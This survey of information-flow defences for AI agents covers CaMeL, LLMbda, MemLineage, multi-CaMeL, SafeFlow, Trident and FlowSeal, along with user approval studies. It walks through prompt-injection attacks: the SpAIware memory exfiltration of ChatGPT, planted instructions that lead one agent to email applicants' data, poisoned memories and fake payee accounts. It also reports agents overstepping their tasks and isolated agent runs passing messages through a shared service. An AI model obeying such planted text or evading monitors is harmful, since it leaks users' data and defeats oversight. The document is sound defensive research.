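Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers got the first two attacks to work and concluded that CaMeL "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks". The strict mode deals with the examples they gave of both. CaMeL's programs have no access to a clock, but people outside the system do. A supplier who receives two messages from the assistant can measure the time between them. To prevent this leak, the company would have to make every run take equally long.

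### Why a monitor of one run can't be exact

A better monitor of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. He proved that they can exactly enforce a policy only if every violation shows up at a definite point within a single run. "Never pay an account outside the register" is such a policy, because the forbidden payment is a violation regardless of what the assistant does in other runs.

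No single run can violate noninterference. If the bookkeeper receives "all invoices paid", the message leaks the balance only if a different balance would have produced a different message. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the name "hyperproperty" for policies like this, which are about a system's whole set of possible runs.

Removing some of a system's possible behaviour can make it violate a hyperproperty and leak information. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that can output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If the system is restricted to outputting the secret bit, every remaining run was possible before, but the output now always equals the secret. A rule about payments doesn't have this problem, because a stricter version can't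 permit a payment that the old one refused.

Two small programs show what this means for a monitor. Each sets y and then shows it to an outsider:

```
Program A:   if x: y = 0   else: y = 0
Program B:   if x: y = 0   else: y = 1
```

Program A always shows 0 and reveals nothing, while Program B reveals x. When x is true, both programs execute the same steps, so a monitor that observes only those steps must treat them alike. It must either stop both, which blocks a harmless program, or let both continue, which allows Program B to leak x. Stopping Program B only when x is false wouldn't prevent the leak, because the outsider would see 0 when x is true and nothing when x is false.

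Practical monitors therefore enforce a substitute for noninterference, which can block safe actions or miss leaks. Tether can block safe actions because it treats any program that reads one file and then writes another as having copied something. According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES deliberately doesn't track secrets that escape through the agent's choice of steps, because tracking them would make it less useful.

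A system can catch more leaks if it analyses the program's text before running it, including the branches that the program won't take. For the four-line program, such an analysis would label y secret after line 3 whatever the value of x. Russo and Sabelfeld proved that no monitor limited to the executed steps can catch every leak and also accept every program that a standard analysis of this type accepts. A monitor that also uses such an analysis can do both. This combined method would suit CaMeL better than an agent that decides on each step as it goes, because CaMeL's whole program exists before the first tool call. It would probably still reject Program A, because the standard analysis registers that a secret branch sets y but ignores that both values are the same.

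*Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) describes another approach, secure multi-execution, which runs a program separately for each level of secrecy and replaces anything above that level with a default value. The accounts assistant could write the bookkeeper's message in a run that never receives the real balance, and the owner's summary in a second run that does. The message then can't depend on the balance. But the company would pay for two runs of the model and would have to ensure that only one of them pays the invoices. The model might also make different choices in each run, so the message could describe payments that the other run didn't make.

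### What LLMbda proves

Garby and colleagues take a third approach and build the protection into a programming language, LLMbda. It is a calculus, a language small enough for mathematicians to prove things about every program written in it. Its programs can send text to a language model, receive an answer, copy or clear the conversation, and run code the model has written. Developers can use these operations to build CaMeL's separation of planning and reading, or a different design.

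Every value in LLMbda has a label, and so does the conversation with the model, because it can leak a secret in the same way as the variable y. Suppose a program sends the model a message saying that a number is 0, sends a correction to 1 only if a secret is true, and then prompts the model for the number. The answer reveals the secret even if the program skipped the correction. LLMbda stops the program when a branch that depends on a secret would add to a public conversation. Code that the model writes takes on the conversation's label, so if the model has already read a stranger's email, anything the code produces counts as untrusted.

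The main theorem has to allow for chance, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. It therefore compares probabilities. Let μ₁ give the probability of each result that an outsider could see with one secret, and let μ₂ do the same with another. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs produce no result. The theorem guarantees that there is a third set of probabilities, ω, for which

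μ₁ ≤ ω and μ₂ ≤ ω for every result, and the total of ω is at most 1

The following cases show what this rules out:

| Results with a low balance | Results with a high balance | Possible in LLMbda? |
|---|---|---|
| "done" 60%, "delayed" 40% | "done" 60%, "delayed" 40% | yes |
| "done" 60%, "delayed" 40% | "done" 40%, "delayed" 60% | no, because ω would total at least 120% |
| "done" 100% | "done" 90%, no result 10% | yes |
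| "done" 100% | no result 100% | yes |

The theorem permits the leak in the last row because its guarantee is "termination-insensitive", meaning it doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from a program not finishing, whether the program ran forever or the monitor blocked it. The two sets of probabilities must be identical if the program always finishes, and can differ only slightly if it nearly always does.

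To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running each program, which skips any calculation as soon as it depends on hidden data. The secret can't affect this version, so it gives the same probabilities for both secrets, and those probabilities serve as ω. It also produces every visible result at least as often as the real program does.

The proof is in Lean and covers every program in the calculus, including programs that generate and run code. FIDES has a proof for one agent loop, and CaMeL has no comparable proof. Garby and colleagues also proved in Lean that their interpreter, the software that calls the model, follows the calculus's definition. This removes a common weakness, in which the working program departs from the design that was proved. The language is also usable enough that an agent written in it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with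 its policy checks turned off.

Several things remain outside the theorem:

- It covers one run of a program. If someone restarts the program from outside, as CaMeL's loop does, each run may reveal another bit.
- It describes results and says nothing about how long they took.
- It relies on the developer to label sources correctly and to put checks in front of sensitive tools.
- It treats tools and data sources as part of the program, while a real bank or mailbox is a separate system that can change by itself.
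- It assumes that the model's answers follow fixed probabilities, and the code that contacts the model over the network is unverified.

A program can also endorse untrusted data. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsement can't release secrets, but it can let a fraudster's account number through, and the calculus doesn't stop a planner from endorsing too much.

Noninterference is also stricter than CaMeL's aim. CaMeL keeps strangers' text from adding steps to the plan, but lets it influence which of the planned branches the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering". Users often want this, for example when the assistant should alert the owner only if a supplier threatens legal action. How much power branch steering gives a stranger depends on the plan. In two of Garby and colleagues' tests, with CaMeL's policy checks off, the user asked the agent to follow a file's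 instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so whoever had written the file could choose among the tools.

### Harm through text alone

Some attacks work without a forbidden action or a leaked secret. Suppose a supplier's email persuades the model to leave a disputed bill out of the owner's weekly summary, or to add that she should call a certain number to confirm the company's bank details. Sending her the summary is still an allowed action. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL explicitly doesn't try to prevent such harms. One example is the phishing message that Bunq's assistant delivered to a customer.

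A perfect proof of noninterference wouldn't help either, because the summary is labeled untrusted and noninterference allows untrusted text to influence an untrusted result. The damage happens when she believes the summary and acts on it, which no monitor around the assistant can detect.

The company can still make the owner less dependent on the model's wording. Ordinary software could take the payments and the balance directly from the bank and print them above the model's summary. It could also list every email the assistant read, so that a missing bill would be easier to notice. The summary could carry a warning that it draws on outside mail. None of this would show her whether a supplier's explanation for a higher price was true. To check that, she would have to ask someone other than the supplier.

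## Keeping track across memory and several agents

The methods described so far mostly track labels through a single run of one agent. But many agents keep notes between runs or share a task with other agents, and text can then lose its label even if its wording doesn't change.

Suppose the accounts assistant reads an email in March from a fraudster posing as a supplier, Acme. The email says Acme will have a new bank account from June. No payment is due, so the assistant saves a note with the new account number. In June the owner asks it to pay Acme. The email is no longer in the model's context, so the assistant takes the number from its own memory. If the monitor trusts that memory, it will trust the fraudster's number even though nobody has endorsed it.

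Summaries cause the same problem. When a conversation gets too long for the model, many agents replace it with a summary, which mixes the owner's words with those of strangers. A result that one agent passes to another can also lose its label, because the second agent may treat the whole message as its user's request.

A tracking system has to keep labels for as long as the agent keeps the text. In one of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on day 1 and uses it in a report on day 4. NeuroTaint can connect the report to the forecast because it saves its tracking data after the first session and reloads it for the second.

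### Spyware in ChatGPT's memory

In 2024 OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT that stores facts about the user for later conversations. Johann Rehberger found that outsiders could write to it, and described the attack on his blog in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. It worked against the macOS app in four steps:

1. The user asked ChatGPT to read a web page or document with hidden instructions.
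2. The instructions made ChatGPT save a false memory, which told it to load an invisible image from the attacker's server and put the user's data in the image's address.
3. ChatGPT loaded this memory in every new conversation, along with the user's real preferences.
4. Each time the app fetched the image, the attacker received the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

The app lacked an integrity check on writes to memory, which would have kept text from a web page out of a store meant for the user's preferences. It also needed to check which servers it could contact before sending data out. OpenAI had introduced such a check in December 2023, but only for the web version, and the macOS app came out later without it.

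Rehberger reported the false memories in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. He demonstrated the whole attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the app in September. The fix only blocked the route by which data left the app. When Embrace The Red published the details, a web page could still create memories, which an attacker could use for scams or misinformation.

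### Poisoned memories in 2026

Companies have since tried to plant memories for advertising. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?*, from February 2026, describes links that open an AI assistant with a prompt filled in. The prompt requests a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. They don't report how many worked, and the effect varied between assistants. These prompts arrive through the user's input box, so labelling software can mistake them for the user's request, just as it can with pasted text.

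Email attacks can also succeed without the user noticing. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if a single email makes the agent save a false memory, the agent's reply doesn't reveal this, and the memory affects its later behaviour. In 56 test cases, attacks succeeded 87.5 percent of the time against OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, running GPT-5.4, and 71.4 percent of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6. The attackers had trained a model to write the emails and got no feedback from the target during the attack. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that stays inactive until the user discusses a sensitive subject such as health or money, then makes the agent leak the conversation.

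### Storing the label with the note

The simplest remedy is to save a label with every note. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line environment for agents, stores each file's label in the file system's record of that file, so the label remains after the session ends and applies whichever path an agent uses to open the file. Programs outside the agent's sandbox can still change the label, so Flowsh relies on the rest of the user's computer being trustworthy.

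A note that a model writes from several sources also needs a record of those sources. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, show why a digital signature isn't enough. If an agent summarises a fraudulent web page and signs the summary, the signature is genuine, because the agent did write it. MemLineage therefore also records which earlier entries were in the model's context and gives each of these "parents" a weight from 0 to 1 for its influence on the new entry. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust. A new entry c gets

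trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents p with weight w(p, c) > τ

where τ is a cut-off. If every parent has a weight of 1, this is the union rule again, with its label explosion. If a model estimates the weights, the system raises fewer false alarms but may lose the trail. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the weights fall with each successive summary:

0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22

If the cut-off is 0.3, the fifth summary has no parent above that value. By default, MemLineage then treats the summary as trusted, even though the chain began with an attacker's text. A company can change this default, but doing so causes more false alarms.

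Before a sensitive action, MemLineage checks where each argument came from. A payee may come from a trusted bill or a new request by the user, but not from an outsider's to-do item. The accounts assistant could therefore use the March note as a reminder to check Acme's account, but not as the source of the number. In scripted tests, MemLineage stopped all three types of memory attack, while signatures alone stopped one. It also stopped all six attacks in a banking test that the researchers had deliberately made easy to attack. None of these attacks was tailored to the defence, so the tests don't show how easily an attacker could manipulate the weights.

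### From one protected agent to another

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans an agent's actions. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In their October 2026 experiment, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. The coordinator had two other agents to call, one for the database and one for sending messages. In simplified form, its program was:

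```
info    = database_agent("Get all the job applications.")
summary = ask_isolated_model("Summarise this", info)
message_agent("Send this summary to Julie: " + summary)
```

The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. It didn't affect the first two agents, whose planning models never read the data. But the last line puts the summary inside a request to the third agent, whose planner trusts the requests it receives. That planner wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' data to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They also prove that if a system has two or more such agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, and the agents can pass results along freely, some user request will let that data change another agent's plan.

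Their extension, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into two parts:

```
message_agent(
    message   = "Send the summary to the recipient.",
    variables = {"recipient": "Julie", "summary": summary})
```

The receiving agent's planner sees only the message, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their labels, and the agent's program can use them without showing them to the planner.

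To test this, the researchers divided the tools in AgentDojo among several agents and ran 949 attacks for each model and setup. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
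| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Every attack that got past separate CaMeL agents was a case of boundary laundering. The 0.2 percent figure probably understates the danger, because the attacks came from a benchmark for single agents and didn't specifically target handovers between agents.

CaMeL itself accounts for most of the drop in task completion. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Some tasks failed because an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for a different period. The coordinator's program, written in advance, then used the wrong figures.

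Multi-CaMeL covers only systems in which each agent takes requests from a single coordinator and keeps no memory between them. If an agent remembered earlier requests, untrusted text from one could affect later ones. Agents that share a memory or message each other freely would need further rules.

### SafeFlow: holding back risky outputs

Multi-CaMeL assumes that the user is honest. Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, published in July, also consider harmful requests that a system splits into innocent-looking steps. For example, one agent reads a configuration file, a second extracts a password-like token from it, and a third emails the token to an outsider. SafeFlow tracks such a chain with seven labels:

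| Role | Labels |
|---|---|
| protected source | sensitive data read; credentials accessed |
| risky output | data sent outside; privileged command; code execution; destructive change |
| control | text that could override the agents' instructions |

The set of labels is fixed, so the model that assigns them can't add new ones while the agents are working. If it returns an unknown label, SafeFlow holds back any risky output connected with that label.

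SafeFlow lets an agent run low-risk steps immediately. The agent can also prepare a risky output, such as an email, but SafeFlow holds it until fixed rules have examined the path that led to it. SafeFlow releases the output only if the task requires it, the recipient is authorised and no rule forbids the path. In the example, SafeFlow blocks the email because the path leads from a credential to an outsider.

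Without a defence, 305 of 440 harmful tasks succeeded (69.3 percent). SafeFlow reduced that to 56 (12.7 percent), but it also lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks from about 95 to 91 percent. Attacks designed to hide the path succeeded between 20.9 and 24.5 percent of the time. When only three of the seven labels could pass between agents, the success rate of ordinary attacks rose from 12.7 to 22.8 percent.

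SafeFlow's rules are exact, but language models assign some of the labels and reconstruct what each agent was doing. SafeFlow also fails when the activity log lacks a link between two steps, because the rules then treat the steps as unrelated. So it offers no guarantee like multi-CaMeL's, although it covers some attacks that multi-CaMeL doesn't.

### A payment that passes through three agents

Suppose the company splits the accounts assistant into three agents. The mail agent reads invoices, the bookkeeping agent compares them with the ledger and supplier register, and only the payment agent can move money. The owner asks them to pay the week's invoices. Acme has sent a bill for €490, and the same email gives a new account number.

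If the agents exchange plain text, the payment agent receives an amount and an account number but can't tell whether the number came from the register or from the email. To decide correctly, its monitor needs four more things:

| What the message must carry | In this case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| the source of each value | amount from Acme's email, account from the register | the emailed account number passes for the registered one |
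| the label of each value | amount untrusted, account trusted | the monitor can't tell which values need a further check |
| the owner's original permission | pay this week's invoices, up to €5,000 each | a hijacked mail agent orders a payment when she asked only for a summary |
| proof that nobody altered the message | a signature over all of the above and the invoice number | an agent along the way relabels the emailed number as trusted |

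The message then passes through these steps:

1. The software around the mail agent labels the €490 as untrusted, records the email it came from and signs the result.
2. The software around the bookkeeping agent adds the account number from the register, with its trusted label, and signs the new message together with a reference to the first.
3. The payment agent's monitor verifies both signatures and the owner's permission. The policy accepts an untrusted amount if it matches an unpaid invoice and is below €5,000, but it requires a trusted account number. The payment goes through.

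If the email had misled the bookkeeping agent into using the new account number, that number would still carry an untrusted label, and the monitor would block the payment. This works only if the tracking software holds the signing keys, because a hijacked model with access to a key could sign a false label.

Agents may narrow the owner's permission as they pass it on, but they must never widen it. If P₀ is the set of actions the owner allowed, and P₁ and P₂ are the sets that the next two agents receive, then P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀ must hold. The delegation tokens described earlier can carry these limits.

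### A trusted agent working for an untrusted one

If a message doesn't include the owner's permission, the payment agent could become a confused deputy, using its privileges for anyone who can send it a request. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which presents the AI company Perplexity's advice to NIST, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent with few privileges can get a more privileged one to act for it. This can happen without a direct request. If the mail agent writes "Acme: ready to pay" in a shared file and the payment agent acts on whatever it finds there, nobody has clearly authorised the payment.

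The trusted intermediary can also be an ordinary program. In the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, the agents used the shared package service to reach the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that they used it to pass messages between runs that were supposed to be isolated. The service had permission to make outside requests and store files, but didn't check on whose behalf it was acting.

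### Labels from another organisation

If Acme's own billing agent sends the invoice, its message may carry labels that the company doesn't use. "Confidential" might mean that only Acme's managers may read the message, or that any customer may. The two companies could agree on a translation, but the accounts assistant still couldn't check whether Acme had applied its labels correctly. Ouyang and Hou treat messages from agents on systems outside the company's control as external, whatever labels they carry. This is safe but discards useful information. The company can also label its ledger as secret before sharing part of it with Acme, but it can't force Acme's software to obey the label.

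### Shared stores that fill up with labels

A memory that several agents share gradually collects the labels of everything they put in it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread when agents remember what they read and nobody can remove a label. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

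Labels spread furthest when agents had to pass information through others. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20 in a task, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Using more agents reduced the spread but created more connections to monitor. Five agents that can all talk to each other have 10 links, and 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, but no arrangement prevented the spread completely. The simulation assumed that a coordinator takes on the label of everything it forwards. Multi-CaMeL's coordinator might do better, because its planner can forward a value without reading it.

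Clearing the memory after each task would stop the labels from accumulating, but the company would also lose track of what it had already revealed. Two individually harmless answers, given on different days, may together disclose a secret. GAAP, a system described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), therefore keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.

### Memories whose source has gone

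Notes that an agent saved before the company introduced labels don't have any. The company may be unable to check where these notes came from, because the original email no longer exists or the web page has changed. MemLineage stores a digital fingerprint of each source, which can confirm that a surviving email is the original but can't recover a deleted one. The cautious choice is to label all these older notes untrusted and use them only as reminders.

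A note can also become outdated while it is still labelled "trusted". The assistant may have copied Acme's account number from the register two years ago, and Acme may really have changed banks since then. The assistant should therefore look up the number again before every payment. Other notes can't be checked against a register. If the assistant has a note of unknown origin that the owner likes to pay Acme early, it has to ask her whether that is true.

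## Approving exceptions during a task

Asking the owner is one way to settle a question that the rules leave open. Such questions keep arising, because nobody can foresee everything when writing a policy. The accounts assistant might meet any of these in a single week:

- The bank retires the payment service that the assistant was told to use, and the old service returns an error naming its replacement.
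- A roofer repairs the office roof after a storm and emails a bill for €1,800. The bill is genuine, but the roofer's account isn't in the supplier register.
- The outside bookkeeper needs the bank balance on 31 December for the annual accounts, but the policy keeps the balance from outsiders.

Using the new payment service requires widening a permission, which adds an action to those the policy allows. Paying the roofer requires endorsing one account number, without changing the rule about registered accounts. Sending the balance requires declassifying one figure for one recipient. The company could also pay the roofer by dropping the rule about registered accounts, but that would allow payments to any account, not just the roofer's.

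Xiang and colleagues show that a single rule can be both too strict and too loose. CaMeL's policy for a payment tool accepts a recipient only if the user named it. The policy would block the request "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com" if the account number is in the bill. But the policy sets no condition on the amount. If a user wants to repay a friend for flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a false price on a web page could inflate the payment.

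### When the reason comes from a stranger

All three kinds of exception are dangerous because the reason for making one often comes from text an attacker could have written. A false error message can name the attacker's server as the new payment service, and a fraudster can send a fake bill in a roofer's name.

A useful check therefore relies on something the attacker can't influence. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) calls this robust endorsement. The value being checked may affect only whether it passes, not what it is compared with or how. Asking a second model whether "termcolor" is the software package that prints coloured text isn't robust, because an attacker can choose a package name that could sway the model, such as one beginning "this-is-the-right-package". Comparing an account number with the supplier register is robust, because an attacker can make the comparison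 fail but can't make it accept a number of their choice. The roofer isn't in the register, so the company needs another independent source.

One endorsement can also lead to more. If a program endorses a stranger's text and a model then writes code from it, that code counts as trusted and may endorse further text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proposes adding an extra label to anything already endorsed, so that the program stops if it tries to endorse it again.

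Exceptions are safer when they are narrow. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may suggest a value, such as a date range or an approval number, but trusted code must check it and release it for one field. Any explanation that comes with the value is still treated as ordinary data. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release of a secret to the sender, the recipient and the exact content, and allows it once, so permission to send the bookkeeper December's balance wouldn't cover January's.

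### Who may rewrite the policy?

The simplest option is to let nobody approve exceptions. If the plan and policy are fixed before the assistant reads any mail, no email can change them, but the assistant then can't switch to the new payment service. Xiang and colleagues describe a similar agent that would keep calling a retired web address and never finish. Its plan could include alternatives for a few expected errors, but not for everything that might go wrong while fixing a program.

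Progent can instead have a model revise the rules as tool results arrive. According to *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), Progent needs approval to expand the rules but not to narrow them. Xiang and colleagues object that the model revising the rules reads the raw results, so an attacker can put instructions to it there. If an email led the model to treat the roofer as an approved supplier, the monitor would enforce the fraudster's rule. The approval step helps only if the approver sometimes refuses, and *Trident* (2026) notes that Progent's evaluation approves every update by default.

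Xiang and colleagues argue that some of these decisions need a model, because fixed code can't determine whether a new web address serves the user's task. But they would show the model only a structured record of the task and the proposed change, such as "replace /v1/invoices with /v2/invoices/search", and never the error message. This gives an attacker little chance to persuade the model, although they may still choose the address and give it a plausible name. Xiang and colleagues accept that relying on a model's judgement rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make attacks difficult, as a sensible human assistant would.

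*Trident*, from November, goes further and keeps everything that happens during the task away from the model that writes the policy. In its main example, a manager forwards a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to deal with the requests in it and pay the invoice. Before the agent reads the email, the policy model chooses from templates that an administrator has written. One template permits a single payment of up to $5,000 to account θ, provided that θ comes from the company's vendor records. The model can lower the limit but can't raise it. When the agent later looks up the caterer, ordinary software fills in θ from those records, so a different account number in the email has no effect.

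The planning model still has to learn what the caterer wants. A separate model reads the email and answers fixed questions, and the monitor charges each answer to a budget measured in bits. Whether the email contains an invoice costs 1 bit, and which of three known vendors sent it costs log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Those two answers can steer the planner in at most 2 × 3 = 6 ways. In general, with β bits for answers and σ bits for messages about success or failure,

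number of visible action sequences an attacker can choose among ≤ 2^(β+σ)

for fixed random choices and fixed decisions by the user. The researchers proved this in Lean. A budget of 20 bits already allows about a million sequences, so the bound says most when budgets are small. But every action in every sequence must still satisfy the administrator's policy.

*Trident* completed between 54 and 74 percent of 45 tasks written for its evaluation while under attack, depending on the model. None of the tested attacks succeeded when a person reviewed exceptions. The budgets in the main runs were too large to restrict the planner, so the completion rates don't show the effect of a tight budget.

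### Why only widening needs an authority

A policy that only gets narrower keeps every earlier prohibition, so even a hijacked model could narrow it without permitting a forbidden payment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds the conditions that the policy's terms keep their meaning and that the monitor keeps enforcing it correctly. Suppose the assistant lowers its payment limit from €5,000 to €2,000 while someone adds a fraudster's account to the register. "Registered account" now includes the fraudster's, so the policy permits payments to it that were refused before, even though the limit is lower. An attacker who can trigger narrowing may also stop the company from paying its bills.

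Widening a policy comes with no such guarantee, because it permits something that the old policy refused, and no one can tell from the old policy whether that is harmless. Someone with the authority to accept the risk has to decide. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rules out giving external content that authority. In *Trident*, the user can approve one exact call or confirm a new rule for the rest of the task, but neither may allow more than the administrator's policy does.

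Exceptions also need to expire. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, warns of "privilege drift", in which a permission granted for one purpose comes to cover another. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* adds that the agent itself may change. A permission the owner gave in March may not suit an assistant that has since switched to a new model and accumulated six months of memories.

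### Checking a message before it leaves

An exception for the bookkeeper needs a check that the message reveals only what the company agreed to release. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, describe a system from September called FlowSeal that compares outgoing text with the secrets it might contain:

1. The user, or software acting for them, registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted recipients.
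2. When the agent reads something, FlowSeal notes which of these records it contained. A summary takes on the restrictions of all its sources.
3. When the agent tries to send or share something, code outside the agent intercepts it. Messages to trusted recipients pass, and messages to blocked ones don't.
4. For any other recipient, a separate model receives the records the agent has read and the exact outgoing text. It answers SAFE or BLOCKED, and it should block anything that reveals, confirms, denies or paraphrases a record.
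5. After a block, the agent can ask the record's owner to authorise the release.

Because code starts the check, an attacker can't avoid it by disguising the request. Shim and colleagues tried three disguises on an agent that held confidential information, such as a man's medical diagnosis. They compared FlowSeal with a defence whose prompt told the agent to get consent before answering requests for information. The table shows the share of secret items that leaked:

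| What the attacker asks the agent to do | Consent rules in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| fill in its part of a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| delete the false entries from a list of true and false ones | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| reply "completed" by email and put the details on a shared page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

In the second case the agent writes nothing secret, but the entries it leaves in place are the true ones. FlowSeal completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7 percent for the consent rules and 75.9 percent for the best other defence.

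FlowSeal did worse at making exceptions. When the recipient had a legitimate need and the owner was ready to consent, it delivered only 32.7 percent of the records, while four other defences delivered between 61 and 86 percent. Agents using FlowSeal asked for consent less often. The bookkeeper might well have to request the balance more than once.

### When the checker is a model

Shim and colleagues prove that no protected information reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. This narrows the search for weaknesses to the checker's errors, but the proof puts no limit on how often those errors occur. The guarantee's practical value therefore depends on the model's judgement. When the researchers replaced the model with a rule that always answered SAFE, leakage in the shared-document attack rose from 0.5 to 24.9 percent. With a rule that always answered BLOCKED,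 the agent completed no harmless tasks.

That judgement fails mainly on paraphrases, and the checker sometimes blocks a harmless message that only mentions a record by name. The low leak rates come from tests using attacks designed against other defences. Shim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the checker could spread one fact over several harmless-looking messages. The checker also reads the outgoing text, so an attacker who can influence that text might include instructions to the checker. FlowSeal's threat model leaves out prompt injection.

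SafeFlow, by Dai and colleagues, avoids this weakness because a model's explanations can't clear a label. But its fixed release rules can't determine whether "cash is tight this month" reveals the bank balance.

Another remedy is to restrict what the judging model reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the tool results, which could contain planted instructions, and the agent's comments, so that the agent can't persuade the judge to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, the judge blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went too far.

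In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Restricting the judge's input makes it harder to persuade, but no better at deciding what counts as permission. Sistla and colleagues also found missed attacks when they tested the same feature.

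### How carefully do people approve?

When people decide instead, they approve nearly everything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97 percent of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated judge blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

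The testers weren't risking their own work, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated mode, so the gap may be smaller in practice. But the decline over a session doesn't depend on that comparison. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them. They may examine one large decision more carefully than many small ones, although people reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety too.

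Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the task.

| How the participants controlled the assistant | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
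|---|---|---|
| they approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| a model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| they set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3 percent among people who were prompted about every action. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan didn't test that explanation.

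Prompts can also leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In most of these, the user had switched prompts off, but in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run anything the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action. For the roofer's bill, the owner would need to see the amount, the account number, where each came from, and that a bank transfer is hard to reverse.

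### Planning for fewer prompts

Suppose the accounts assistant takes 200 actions a day and the monitor can't decide 5 percent of them:

200 × 0.05 = 10 prompts a day

That is 50 prompts in a five-day week. If one of the 50 is a fraud, "yes" is the right answer 98 percent of the time, and people learn to stop reading prompts when the answer is almost always "yes". An assistant that asked about every action would reach 50 prompts a quarter of the way through its first day.

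Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, try to reduce the number of approvals by telling the agent what the monitor will allow. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES, which hides untrusted text in variables. Prudentia is given each tool's policy and must give a reason before opening a variable. It can also ask the user to endorse the variable's contents. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of giving ten approvals.

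On AgentDojo with the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals for all the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 36.8. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2 percent compared with 75.7 percent. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 percent of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for an agent that asked before every consequential action.

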